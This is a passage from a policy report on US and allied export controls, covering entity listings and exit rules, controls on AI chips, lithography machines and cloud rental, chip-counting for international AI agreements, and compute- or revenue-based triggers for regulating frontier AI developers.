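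Both governments have kept listing firms during the truce. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing, not exports. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to the list (Arnold & Porter, *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies*, 2026). The same update added 65 names and removed 10 (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*, 2026).

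China responded by barring 46 American companies from government contracts. Squire Patton Boggs' *Dueling Lists* points out that most of them were already under Chinese restrictions and that the big defence contractors among them had almost no Chinese government business to lose. China gave up little by listing them again and gained another measure it could later suspend.

### What a firm gains from reform

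A listing can push a firm to reform only if the firm expects reform to get it off the list. If removal is too easy, however, the firm can make a cosmetic change instead, such as a new name or a reshuffled board. For illustration, suppose that removal is worth $100 million to a firm, real reform costs it $30 million and a cosmetic change costs $5 million. Its expected gain from either is:

Expected gain = (chance of removal × value of removal) − cost of the change

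| How officials handle requests | Chance of removal after real reform | Chance after cosmetic change | Gain from real reform | Gain from cosmetic change | Firm's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They almost never remove anyone | 5% | 2% | −$25m | −$3m | Do nothing |
| They remove firms easily | 80% | 70% | $50m | $65m | Cosmetic change |
| They check carefully | 60% | 10% | $30m | $5m | Real reform |

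Real reform costs $25 million more than the cosmetic change, so it is worthwhile for the firm only if it raises the chance of removal by at least 25 percentage points more. Officials' ability to tell the two apart therefore matters more than how readily they grant requests. The firm reforms if officials grant 60 percent of genuine requests and can identify fake ones, but not if they grant 80 percent and cannot tell which are fake.

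Some firms change only their names. BIS listed Tenco Technology in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. Koren and Spicher report that BIS had to update the entry in 2022 and 2024 because the company kept changing its name. OFAC tries to discourage sham reforms by treating a transfer of assets to another sanctioned party as evidence that nothing has really changed.

Removing firms from a list as part of a diplomatic deal further weakens the incentive to reform. The 11 American firms on China's list could do nothing to get their listings suspended, because that depended on talks between the two governments. If Chinese firms expect their own listings to end the same way, they will spend their money on lobbying Beijing instead of reforming.

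A listing meant to deny technology does not depend on any of this. Promising removal could do harm, because a chipmaker that supplies the Chinese military might stop its military work to get off the list, buy the tools it needs and then resume that work. It makes sense to end such a listing once it no longer denies the firm anything, for example because a Chinese company sells an equally good machine. After that, the listing mainly reduces American suppliers' sales.

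BIS can also loosen a listing without removing the firm, by granting licences. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*, it granted more than 2,100 licences for listed companies under the Biden administration, most for sales to SMIC and Huawei. In the last nine months of 2025 it granted 16. The report was written to make the new administration look tougher, and licences vary greatly in size, but the difference is too big to dismiss. SMIC and Huawei stayed on the list throughout, so a count of removals would miss both the loosening and the later tightening.

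### Lifting controls on goods

When BIS lifts a control on goods, buyers do not have to show that they have reformed. In January 2026, for example, it eased controls on some civil drones that can fly for less than an hour, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A small distributor with no lawyers benefited as much as a large one. BIS also relaxed its policy on the H200 chip that month.

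A company can also ask BIS to review a control because foreign suppliers already sell the same item, but few do. PolicyRisk reports that the Commerce Department expects two businesses to spend a total of 510 hours providing information under this procedure. That is 255 hours each, 17 times the estimate for a request to leave a list. The company has to describe a whole market instead of its own conduct, and its competitors benefit equally if it succeeds.

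Governments can also trade away controls on goods. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS made its 140 additions to the Entity List, China banned exports to the United States of very hard industrial materials and of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and optics. It suspended the ban in November 2025. Wang (2026) reports in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* that the suspension now runs until 27 January 2027.

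This concession reached every civilian buyer of these materials in the United States, including companies unknown to either government. China could also reverse it easily by letting the suspension expire, but that would not recover any gallium that buyers had stockpiled in the meantime. Similarly, an AI developer that buys 100,000 H200 chips while controls are relaxed still has them when the controls return.

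### Which control is harder to lift

Listings of firms look harder to lift than controls on goods. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS made 143 additions between March and October 2025, then one removal in November and none in the first half of 2026. In the same period, BIS eased controls on drones, firearms, AI chips and exports to Syria.

After the fall of the Assad government, BIS let exporters send ordinary phones, computers and low-technology goods to Syria without a licence, but it kept the restrictions on listed parties. China similarly suspended the clause on materials in its gallium announcement but kept the clause that bans dual-use exports to American military users.

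Politics probably explains part of the difference. When a popular product is controlled, its manufacturer loses sales to a whole country and so has a strong reason to lobby against the control. When a firm is listed, each American supplier loses only one customer, and the firm has little political support in Washington. An official who removes a firm from the list also takes a personal risk, because the official is likely to be blamed if the firm's products are later found in a missile.

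These cases are too few to settle the question, and some suggest the opposite. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule within six weeks, while the countrywide control on AI chips has lasted since 2022. A low number of removals can also mean that few firms apply. If 20 firms apply and BIS removes four, one applicant in five succeeds, even though only a tiny share of the list comes off. BIS would have to publish the number of requests and refusals to show whether few firms apply or most are refused.

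The US government's screening database records the date each party leaves a list, so a researcher could work out how long listings last. Doing the same for goods would be harder, because BIS often relaxes a control by changing a threshold or a review policy without removing the entry. There is also little research on what happens to firms after removal. Albertson and colleagues kept treating the few removed firms in their data as listed, because they expected the stigma to last, so their results cannot show whether a firm recovers.

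### Designing an exit rule

The published entry for a listed firm should state conditions for removal that are specific enough for an outsider to check. "Stop supporting military modernisation" is too vague. Better conditions for a chip designer would be to end named contracts, sell a named subsidiary and open its sales records to an auditor. BIS may not be able to reveal everything it knows, but it can usually say what it wants the firm to do. If the listing is meant to deny the firm a technology, the entry should instead name that technology and say when withholding it would no longer be useful.

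The conditions will not persuade firms to comply if a single agency can still block removal after a firm has met them. The committee could keep requiring a unanimous vote to set the conditions but decide by majority whether a firm has met them. If it refuses removal, it should give its reasons, leaving out secret evidence, so that the firm knows what it still has to do.

A review date would force officials to reconsider the listing. For a listing meant to change behaviour, the first review should come after about a year, because pressure that works often works early. Officials would also have to decide in advance what happens if they cannot agree. A listing meant to change behaviour could lapse unless the agencies renew it, which is close to the UN's approach. A listing meant to deny technology should continue by default, because an accidental lapse could let the firm buy years' worth of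 equipment in a few weeks.

Very short deadlines mostly help negotiators. The Affiliates Rule and China's measures against the 11 and 16 American firms are all due to return around 10 January 2027, and China's ban on gallium would return less than three weeks later. These dates press both governments to reach a deal, but a two-month suspension is too short for a company to plan a factory around.

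Removal should also come with monitoring that the firm pays for. ZTE's ten-year compliance team is a useful model, although it depended on ZTE's cooperation and Beijing's permission. BIS would have to refuse removal to a Chinese firm whose government blocks inspections, even if the firm is sincere.

If the firm breaks its promises, BIS should be able to restore the restrictions quickly. The simplest method is to suspend a listing for several years before deleting it, so that officials can restore it without building a new case. BIS's 2017 settlement with ZTE included a suspended ban, which is why BIS could act quickly in 2018. The restored listing would also need to cover any company that had taken over the firm's staff, patents or contracts in the meantime.

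For goods, the equivalent of relisting is a cap on how much exporters can ship before the next review. If BIS allowed 20,000 chips in the first six months, it could check where they went before allowing more. Restoring the control would then stop most of the planned sales. Without a cap, buyers could stock up before officials had any results to examine.

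## Controlling the suppliers of AI developers: chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing

AI developers buy chips or rent time on chips that others own. Even the few that design their own chips depend on outside factories, which depend on a handful of toolmakers. A government can therefore restrict a developer through its suppliers. Whether it should restrict sales to named buyers or sales of specified goods depends on how many sellers it has to police, how easily a buyer can order under another name, whether a weaker product would meet the buyer's needs, and whether allies can impose the same restriction.

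| Market | Sellers | Ordering under another name | Making do with less | Help from allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | A few designers, many resellers | Easy for hundreds of chips, harder for tens of thousands | Possible, at a higher cost | Mainly needed for enforcement |
| Chipmaking tools | Five companies with most of the market | Easy on paper, but the plant stays where it is | Possible, with more waste | Essential |
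| Cloud computing | Many, in many countries | Very easy | Possible, with more time | Needed, but few allies have suitable laws |

### AI chips

Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips that US rules restrict, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the most advanced ones. Because there are so few of these companies, BIS can deal with them directly, as it did when it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. Smugglers mostly work further down the supply chain, among server makers, distributors and resellers.

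The United States also needs relatively little legal help from allies here. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips when it revised the controls in November 2026. The rule therefore still covers the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia. Allies matter more for customs checks and inspections.

Chinese developers can use weaker chips, as DeepSeek did, but they eventually need a Chinese supplier. According to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), a former White House and State Department official's testimony to a House subcommittee, the best American AI chips were five times better than the best Chinese ones in November 2025. American companies were also selling far more AI chips than Chinese companies were.

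A restricted company can also try to have a foreign factory make a chip that the company designed. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. A factory can't easily prevent this by checking names, because the customer may be ordering for someone else. It can't rely on the datasheet either, because a designer with one secret customer can safely understate the chip's performance. Nvidia's thousands of customers would notice a false figure.

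BIS addressed this in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A factory must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless BIS has approved the designer or the factory has specific evidence that the chip is harmless. The November 2026 rule removes some ways of overcoming that presumption for designers in any country where AI chips need a licence. A designer in Malaysia therefore has fewer options than it did in October, even if it has no connection with China. The control applies to the good, and the list of approved names only exempts designers from it. A new front company gains nothing by being unknown, because unknown designers get the strictest treatment.

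### Older lithography machines in advanced plants

If Chinese factories could make enough good AI chips, controls on American chips would no longer matter much. The factories need lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon wafers with light. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019.

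Older "immersion" machines use 193-nanometre light and a thin layer of water that sharpens the image. ASML ships about 90 percent of these too. A single exposure is too coarse for an advanced chip, but a factory can print the same layer in two, three or four passes to get much finer features. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made this way in 2022.

*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper by Fedasiuk and Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, faults the way governments have written the restrictions. US rules rely heavily on the Entity List and on what the buyer says it will make. An unlisted plant can buy an immersion lithography machine to make ordinary chips, and then it or a neighbouring plant can use the machine to make advanced ones.

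Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the immersion machines ASML sold to Chinese buyers in 2024 could support several million wafers a year. Chinese buyers took about 90 of the 129 machines shipped, or 70 percent, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Running without a break at 275 wafers an hour, each machine could make 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and the factory has to repeat a dozen or so of the most critical ones.

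Ninety machines at 2.4 million passes each make 216 million passes, enough for 2.7 million wafers at 80 passes per wafer. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the machines never repeat a pass, never stop and make nothing else, though most of them presumably make ordinary chips.

The conclusion holds even if the error is large, though. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million AI dies, the pieces of silicon that go into its processors. If a wafer holds 60 dies and only 20 percent of them work, Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers, or 5 percent of the upper limit. A 20 percent yield is the low end of what Fedasiuk and Torres report for SMIC's newer 5-nanometre process.

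If the lithography machines bought in a single year could meet Huawei's target 20 times over, their proposed ban on new sales would achieve little for several years. China's production of AI chips is still only 1 or 2 percent of that of the United States and its partners, so something other than lithography must be holding it back. Fedasiuk and Torres name memory and chip packaging as the other main bottlenecks.

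Their proposal to stop servicing the machines looks more powerful. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's engineers often do it on site. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep the machines running without these engineers.

### Whose controls left the gap

McGuire agrees that listings cannot keep up with China's new plants and complicated corporate structures. But his testimony suggests that gaps between American and allied controls are also part of the problem. The United States blocks sales of all American tools, even simple ones, to Chinese plants that make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of only certain advanced tools to those plants, and they mostly allow servicing. SMIC South, which has China's largest 7-nanometre production line, has therefore kept receiving allied tools and maintenance while cut off from American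 technology.

In that case BIS had listed the right plant, and the plant didn't need a front company to get around the listing. The listing failed because the most important seller was Dutch. A countrywide control that only the United States applied would fail for the same reason.

Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States and its allies to control lithography machines by technical performance, presume denial of licence applications for every buyer in China, and stop servicing any machine above the performance threshold. They call the first a "capability-based" control, meaning one that sets measurable limits like those for chips rather than relying on officials to judge what might be dangerous. One possible measure is overlay accuracy, or how precisely each pass lines up with the one before, which is a sensible choice because printing a layer in several passes depends on it.

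ASML could respond as Nvidia did, by making a machine just outside the limit. If it used software to make the machine less accurate, the buyer might restore the accuracy later. Since December 2024, BIS has restricted software that unlocks older machines in this way, but Fedasiuk and Torres report that Chinese engineers have kept adapting ASML's equipment with their own tools.

In other respects these machines are about as easy to control as a good can be. Chinese companies bought around 90 in a year, whereas hundreds of thousands of AI chips have been smuggled in total. Each machine fills a large part of a room, and the manufacturer's engineers visit it. A buyer could smuggle one in pieces, but assembling it without ASML would be slow and difficult. A service ban that covered the machine rather than a named firm would also apply whichever company owned the plant, so Huawei's network could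 not avoid it by registering a new company.

### Lost sales, retaliation and Chinese substitutes

The cost would fall mostly on the Netherlands. ASML sold nearly $12 billion of equipment to China in 2024, more than a third of its revenue, and immersion machines alone made up roughly a sixth. Losing those sales could also slow the research that keeps ASML ahead. McGuire says allied companies have taken business from American toolmakers at several advanced Chinese plants, so matching controls would at least spread the losses more evenly.

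The United States could restrict sales of ASML's machines without waiting for allies to agree by extending the foreign direct product rule to them, because they contain American parts such as light sources from Cymer in California. Fedasiuk and Torres would do this only if diplomacy failed. McGuire would suspend the exemptions that key allies now have until their controls match American ones. Either threat might work quickly, but it would give foreign toolmakers a strong reason to design American parts out of their next machines, and the United States would then have less influence over them.

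China would probably retaliate, as Fedasiuk and Torres accept. CSIS reports that Chinese officials have repeatedly threatened countries that considered joining the American controls. The Affiliates Rule lasted six weeks once China responded. A ban that stopped China's ordinary chip plants from buying or repairing machines would do more immediate damage than that rule.

The most serious objection is that a ban would help Chinese toolmakers, whose share of their home market more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, to 14 percent. If ASML can't sell to plants that make simple chips, those plants have to buy Chinese machines, and the revenue funds the development of better ones. A control limited to advanced plants lets ASML keep most of these customers.

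McGuire replies that chipmaking tools are unusually hard to copy. A plant with only Chinese equipment could probably make 90-nanometre chips, a technology from 2004. ASML's chief executive has said that China is 10 to 15 years from matching its most advanced machines. But the loophole concerns older machines, which should take less time to copy. Fedasiuk and Torres mention that SMIC has been testing whether an immersion machine designed for 28-nanometre chips can make 7-nanometre ones. That machine is Chinese, so a ban on ASML's sales would not have stopped the test.

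A countrywide ban combined with a service ban would therefore probably work for some years and then weaken. That could be worthwhile for limiting dangerous AI development while governments work out something better, but it is a poor way to preserve ASML's position in the Chinese market or to keep China dependent on foreign machines indefinitely.

### Why allies can control goods more readily than firms

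Most allied export controls grew out of international agreements on weapons technology, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom. The members agree unanimously on lists of goods, and each government puts them into its own law. A Dutch or Japanese ministry therefore already has the classification numbers, application forms and customs procedures for controlling goods, and can cover a new lithography machine by adding an entry to its list. Restricting a named foreign company often requires a separate legal power, and EU sanctions need the approval of every member state.

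CSIS surveyed the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It found that even allies with no equivalent of the Entity List can generally restrict at least some chips and tools that are not on the international lists. The Netherlands and Japan have done so. Weak legal authority therefore only partly excuses the gaps McGuire describes, and CSIS gives as much weight to enforcement capacity and political will.

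A control on goods is also easier to defend diplomatically. The Dutch government can require a licence for certain machines without mentioning China, then decide each application on its merits. Officials still look at the buyer, but they do not have to accuse it publicly.

Controls on goods can be slow to put in place. Changes to the international control lists require unanimous agreement, and Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which sets one of them, so the United States has had to make separate deals with a few allies at a time. The Netherlands reached an informal understanding with Washington and Tokyo in January 2023. It did not extend its controls to the more capable of the older chipmaking machines until September 2024, and Chinese chipmakers bought heavily in the meantime.

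### Renting chips abroad

Cloud computing looks like the hardest of the three markets to control. Anyone who can afford a few hundred chips can become a seller. A customer can open an account under a new name in a day, and can make up for weaker chips by renting them for longer. Allied governments also have limited power to control services, because international agreements provide for such controls mainly in connection with weapons of mass destruction.

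Until November 2026, BIS did not treat renting out remote access to chips as an export. It took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In August 2026, US officials were mapping how Chinese developers legally rented chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026).

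The new rule still does not license the rental itself. BIS instead requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, of which China is much the most important for AI. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as BIS acknowledged in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.)

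A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H200s to these companies without a licence. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 were 2.7 times the limit. With 757 chips, training V3 would have taken five to six months instead of two, assuming the smaller cluster was equally efficient. The limit is low by the standards of the largest developers, but it would not by itself prevent someone from training a model like V3.

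The rule combines a good, a use and a class of companies:

| Part of the test | What it covers | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| The good | Chips and computers above the published performance thresholds | H20s, however many the data centre has |
| The use | Providing more than 12,000,000 TPP | Smaller volumes, and commercial recommender systems |
| The customer | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the listed countries | Everyone else, including companies with Chinese minority investors |

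Suppose a Shanghai developer rents 2,000 H200s in Norway, then closes its account and rents the same chips through a new Irish subsidiary with a different name and directors. If BIS had put only the developer on the Entity List, the subsidiary would be unlisted, and its ownership would not matter while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. The November rule would apply to the subsidiary just as it did to the developer, because the ultimate parent is still in Shanghai, even if BIS did not know the subsidiary existed.

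BIS already used this test for chip purchases. In June 2026 it issued guidance on sales to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which Beijing criticised. Lawyers regarded the guidance as mainly a clarification (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). The November rule applies the same test to companies that want to use the chips without owning them.

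The rule also covers chips that have already left the factory. If a data centre buys H200s for European customers and later rents more than 757 of them to Chinese companies, it needs a licence for the change. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but much less so for one that has all the chips it wants.

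BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It also seems to leave out data centres in the United States. The licence requirement applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and a Chinese company's rental of American-bought chips in Virginia is neither.

The rule's separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries applies from the first chip. The exemption for American buyers there depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the State Department or the national security adviser. If smugglers move from Malaysia to a sixth country, officials can then extend the requirement to every buyer there with a single decision.

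### How a headquarters test can fail

An AI developer can move its headquarters out of China, as Manus did when it moved to Singapore in 2025. If a developer's founders own it directly and its head office really is in Singapore, it has no Chinese parent, and the November test does not appear to cover it, even if most of its engineers and customers are still in China. Moving a company is harder than renaming it, and the Chinese government may object. But a founder who expects to need foreign chips can avoid the move by starting the company in Singapore.

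The ownership and control checks that BIS requires of data centres and chip exporters are wider than the licence requirement. If Chinese investors owned 45 percent of a Singapore company and chose its chief executive, a data centre's operator would discover this but would still have to decide whether the company had an ultimate parent in China. An operator that wants the company's business has an incentive to decide that it does not.

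Middlemen are another weakness of the rule. It covers indirect access, so a data centre that rents chips to a reseller needs a licence if it knows that the reseller's customers include a large Chinese developer. But the reseller may refuse to name its customers or lie about them. Even C4ADS could not establish who ultimately owned Megaspeed, and a cloud company with a few hundred chips to rent will seldom investigate as thoroughly.

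Customers can also divide their orders. BIS adds data centres together only if their owners have networked them to work as one, so a developer could rent 750 H200s from each of ten unconnected companies and have 7,500 in total. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because the chips could not exchange results fast enough, but it could easily use them to serve customers or to generate the practice answers that newer training methods depend on.

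It is also unclear whether BIS would count several customers in the same building separately or together. BIS's introduction refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". A data centre renting 200 H200s to each of five Chinese companies would be well under the limit if BIS counted them separately but well over it if BIS counted them together. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and this would be a good question for BIS to settle.

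The exemption for recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show people, depends only on how the customer uses the chips. Chinese internet companies run these systems on the same chips that train language models. A company could rent 5,000 H200s for recommendations and train a language model on them at night. The data centre could look for suspicious patterns in power use and network traffic, but it normally cannot see the customer's code.

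The test can also cover harmless companies. Volvo Cars has its headquarters in Sweden, but its parent, Geely, is Chinese. If Volvo wanted to rent 1,000 H200s for crash simulations, the data centre would need a licence. Case-by-case review makes this tolerable if BIS answers promptly.

Even so, the headquarters test is a clear improvement on a list of names for this market. The conditions for selling H200s in China, published in the Federal Register, require the Chinese recipient to screen its customers and prevent remote access by unauthorised parties, such as those on the Entity List. A Chinese cloud company could, for example, meet this requirement and still rent the chips to a listed developer's new subsidiary, as long as it had no reason to think the subsidiary was acting for its parent.

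### Counting chips under an international agreement

With all these controls, one group of countries is trying to restrict another. Some researchers have instead proposed agreements that would start with a count of chips and require every member, including the United States and China, to limit its own large-scale AI development.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes one way to check such a limit. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. The developer would keep enough information about its training runs to explain the records, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

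A fairly small sample would be enough. Suppose a company has 10,000 registered chips and uses 5 percent of them for a forbidden training run. The chance that an inspector who examines n chips finds at least one of the 500 is approximately:

Chance of detection = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a company misuses 5 percent of its chips, inspecting a random sample of 60 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one misused chip. The chance is about the same if the company has a million chips. But inspectors have no chance of finding a chip that is not on the register, so Shavit's method depends on tracking the supply.

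*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to keep them in a monitored facility. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and the 757 H200s that BIS allows without a licence would take 39 days. The BIS limit is 47 times higher because it is meant to keep Chinese companies from renting large clusters, while the agreement is meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model in secret.

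Controls on goods are a good place to begin because nobody knows which company will try to train the next dangerous model, and that company may not exist yet. A treaty that listed companies would also be very hard to negotiate, since each government would want to list the other's developers and protect its own. A limit on chips can use the same wording for both sides. Nuclear inspectors similarly keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, whichever company or ministry holds them.

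Advanced chips are also practical to count because they come from a small number of factories, and each can carry a serial number or a secret key from the day it is made. A register of chips would still record owners, so false names would still cause some trouble, but an inspector could ask to see the chip itself.

Chips already in use would be the hardest to register. Owners of smuggled chips would have reason to fear that registering them would expose how they got them. Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips have been smuggled into China. If 1 percent of these stayed off the register and ended up with one developer, that developer would have about 4,700 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. An agreement would therefore need an amnesty for people who declare smuggled chips, and inspectors would have to look for undeclared data centres in other ways, such as by checking electricity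 use.

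## Controlling frontier AI developers: by company, by model or by name

Inspectors who count chips can tell who is able to train a dangerous model, but to influence how a company trains, tests and guards its models, a government has to regulate the developer itself. It must first decide which developers to cover. It can choose them by a feature of the model, usually training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training), or by a feature of the company, such as revenue or research spending, or it can name them individually.

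A compute trigger works much like a control on goods, and naming a developer works like the Entity List. A revenue or spending trigger is like the headquarters test for renting chips abroad, in that it depends on who the company is but doesn't require officials to have identified it beforehand.

### Counting operations

The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published for the EU's AI Act describe two ways to estimate training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's design. In simplified form:

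Operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × training time

Operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. DeepSeek trained V3 for two months on 2,048 H800s, which at 40 percent of peak speed comes to 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴.

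The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and three American states have chosen 10²⁶. V3 used less than half of the European figure and about 4 percent of the American one, so neither would have covered it. The state laws target much bigger projects than the November 2026 cloud rule does. A developer renting the 757 H200s that BIS allows without a licence would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

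### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should cover large developers rather than models that exceed a compute threshold. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the bill's threshold but outperformed many leading models at coding.

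Models like o1 give better answers when they reason for longer, so their abilities depend partly on how much computing power the user pays for at run time. A limit on training compute does not cover this run-time computing power.

Counting the training compute is also harder than the formulas suggest. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several open questions:

- If one model writes practice data for another, does the computing power for writing it count?
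- If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the lost work count?
- If a model keeps learning while customers use it, when does training end?
- If a covered model designs a more efficient successor that needs fewer operations than the threshold, is the successor covered?

A legislature could answer all of these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and a developer would have reason to prefer whichever counting method kept its model below the threshold.

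Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any person or company that "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on covered AI research and development, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means developing or training advanced models on large and varied data, aiming to match typical human reasoning across many kinds of tasks. Legislators could choose a different amount or count only spending on computing power.

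Some supporters of regulating AI by company compare developers to banks. Regulators supervise a whole bank because a failure in one part can make its products elsewhere dangerous overnight, whereas a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it once. An AI developer might similarly let a foreign government steal a training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and neither failure is a property of any model. Two models can also be riskier together than apart, if one is a capable agent and the other can provide information about biological weapons.

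Regulating the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model, which is difficult because developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software. Under a company-based law, a developer could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or selling.

This last argument is convincing, but the sample trigger has accounting problems of its own. Officials would have to decide whether a chip used to serve customers by day and run experiments at night is a research expense, and whether a company should count a chip's full price in the year of purchase. Accountants and tax authorities are at least familiar with these questions.

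### Small developers and harmless projects

The main objection to a company trigger is that a small developer might make a dangerous model. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for V3. That figure leaves out most of what the company spent, but a company could still build a model of that quality for far less than a $1 billion threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They expect frontier companies to pose distinctive risks, and so to need their own rules, even if dangerous abilities spread. They admit that they have no very good answer for everyone behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had the dangerous abilities, a separate company-based law could cover them. If many did, a government might have to restrict who could possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without international cooperation.

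The opposite objection is that a company trigger also covers harmless work. A developer that spends $2 billion on language models may also have a small team forecasting the weather, and a company-wide law could require reports on both. Such a trigger may be acceptable for disclosure but much too broad for a ban. Reporting on the weather team would add only a few pages to a quarterly report, but requiring permission for each training run could delay the team's work by months.

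*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute, with the law applying to any developer that exceeds either one. Machine-written training data is cheap but takes a lot of computing power, while data written by people is expensive but takes none. A developer can therefore lower one total by raising the other. If a law applies only when both totals are high, the developer can avoid it by getting one of them below its threshold. Nvidia designed the A800 to avoid the 2022 chip rule in the same way, by falling below one of the rule's two thresholds.

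### The laws in force

The EU's trigger is the closest to a pure model test. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level, based on criteria such as its size, its training data and the kinds of input it handles. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

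These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office can now demand information, evaluate models and require providers to reduce risks. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It also reports that the guidelines count the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, which settles one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions.

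In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies, because it gives a small office a clear way to decide which models to look at. He doubts it can cover reasoning at run time unless officials interpret the Act's phrase about "cumulative" training compute quite broadly. He also thinks pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, might have little room left to improve.

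That part of Caputo's argument is out of date. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Bigger training runs alone should not have produced this speed-up. If better methods are responsible, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is becoming more capable each year, which weakens the threshold for a different reason from the one Caputo gave.

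California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, combines a model test with a company test. The text on the legal site Counsel Stack defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A "large frontier developer" must also, together with its affiliates, have had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it, while the others have lighter duties.

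According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill before passing it, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. A state agency will recommend changes each year, but the legislature must pass them. California's threshold will therefore be slower to update than BIS's chip thresholds, which officials can change themselves.

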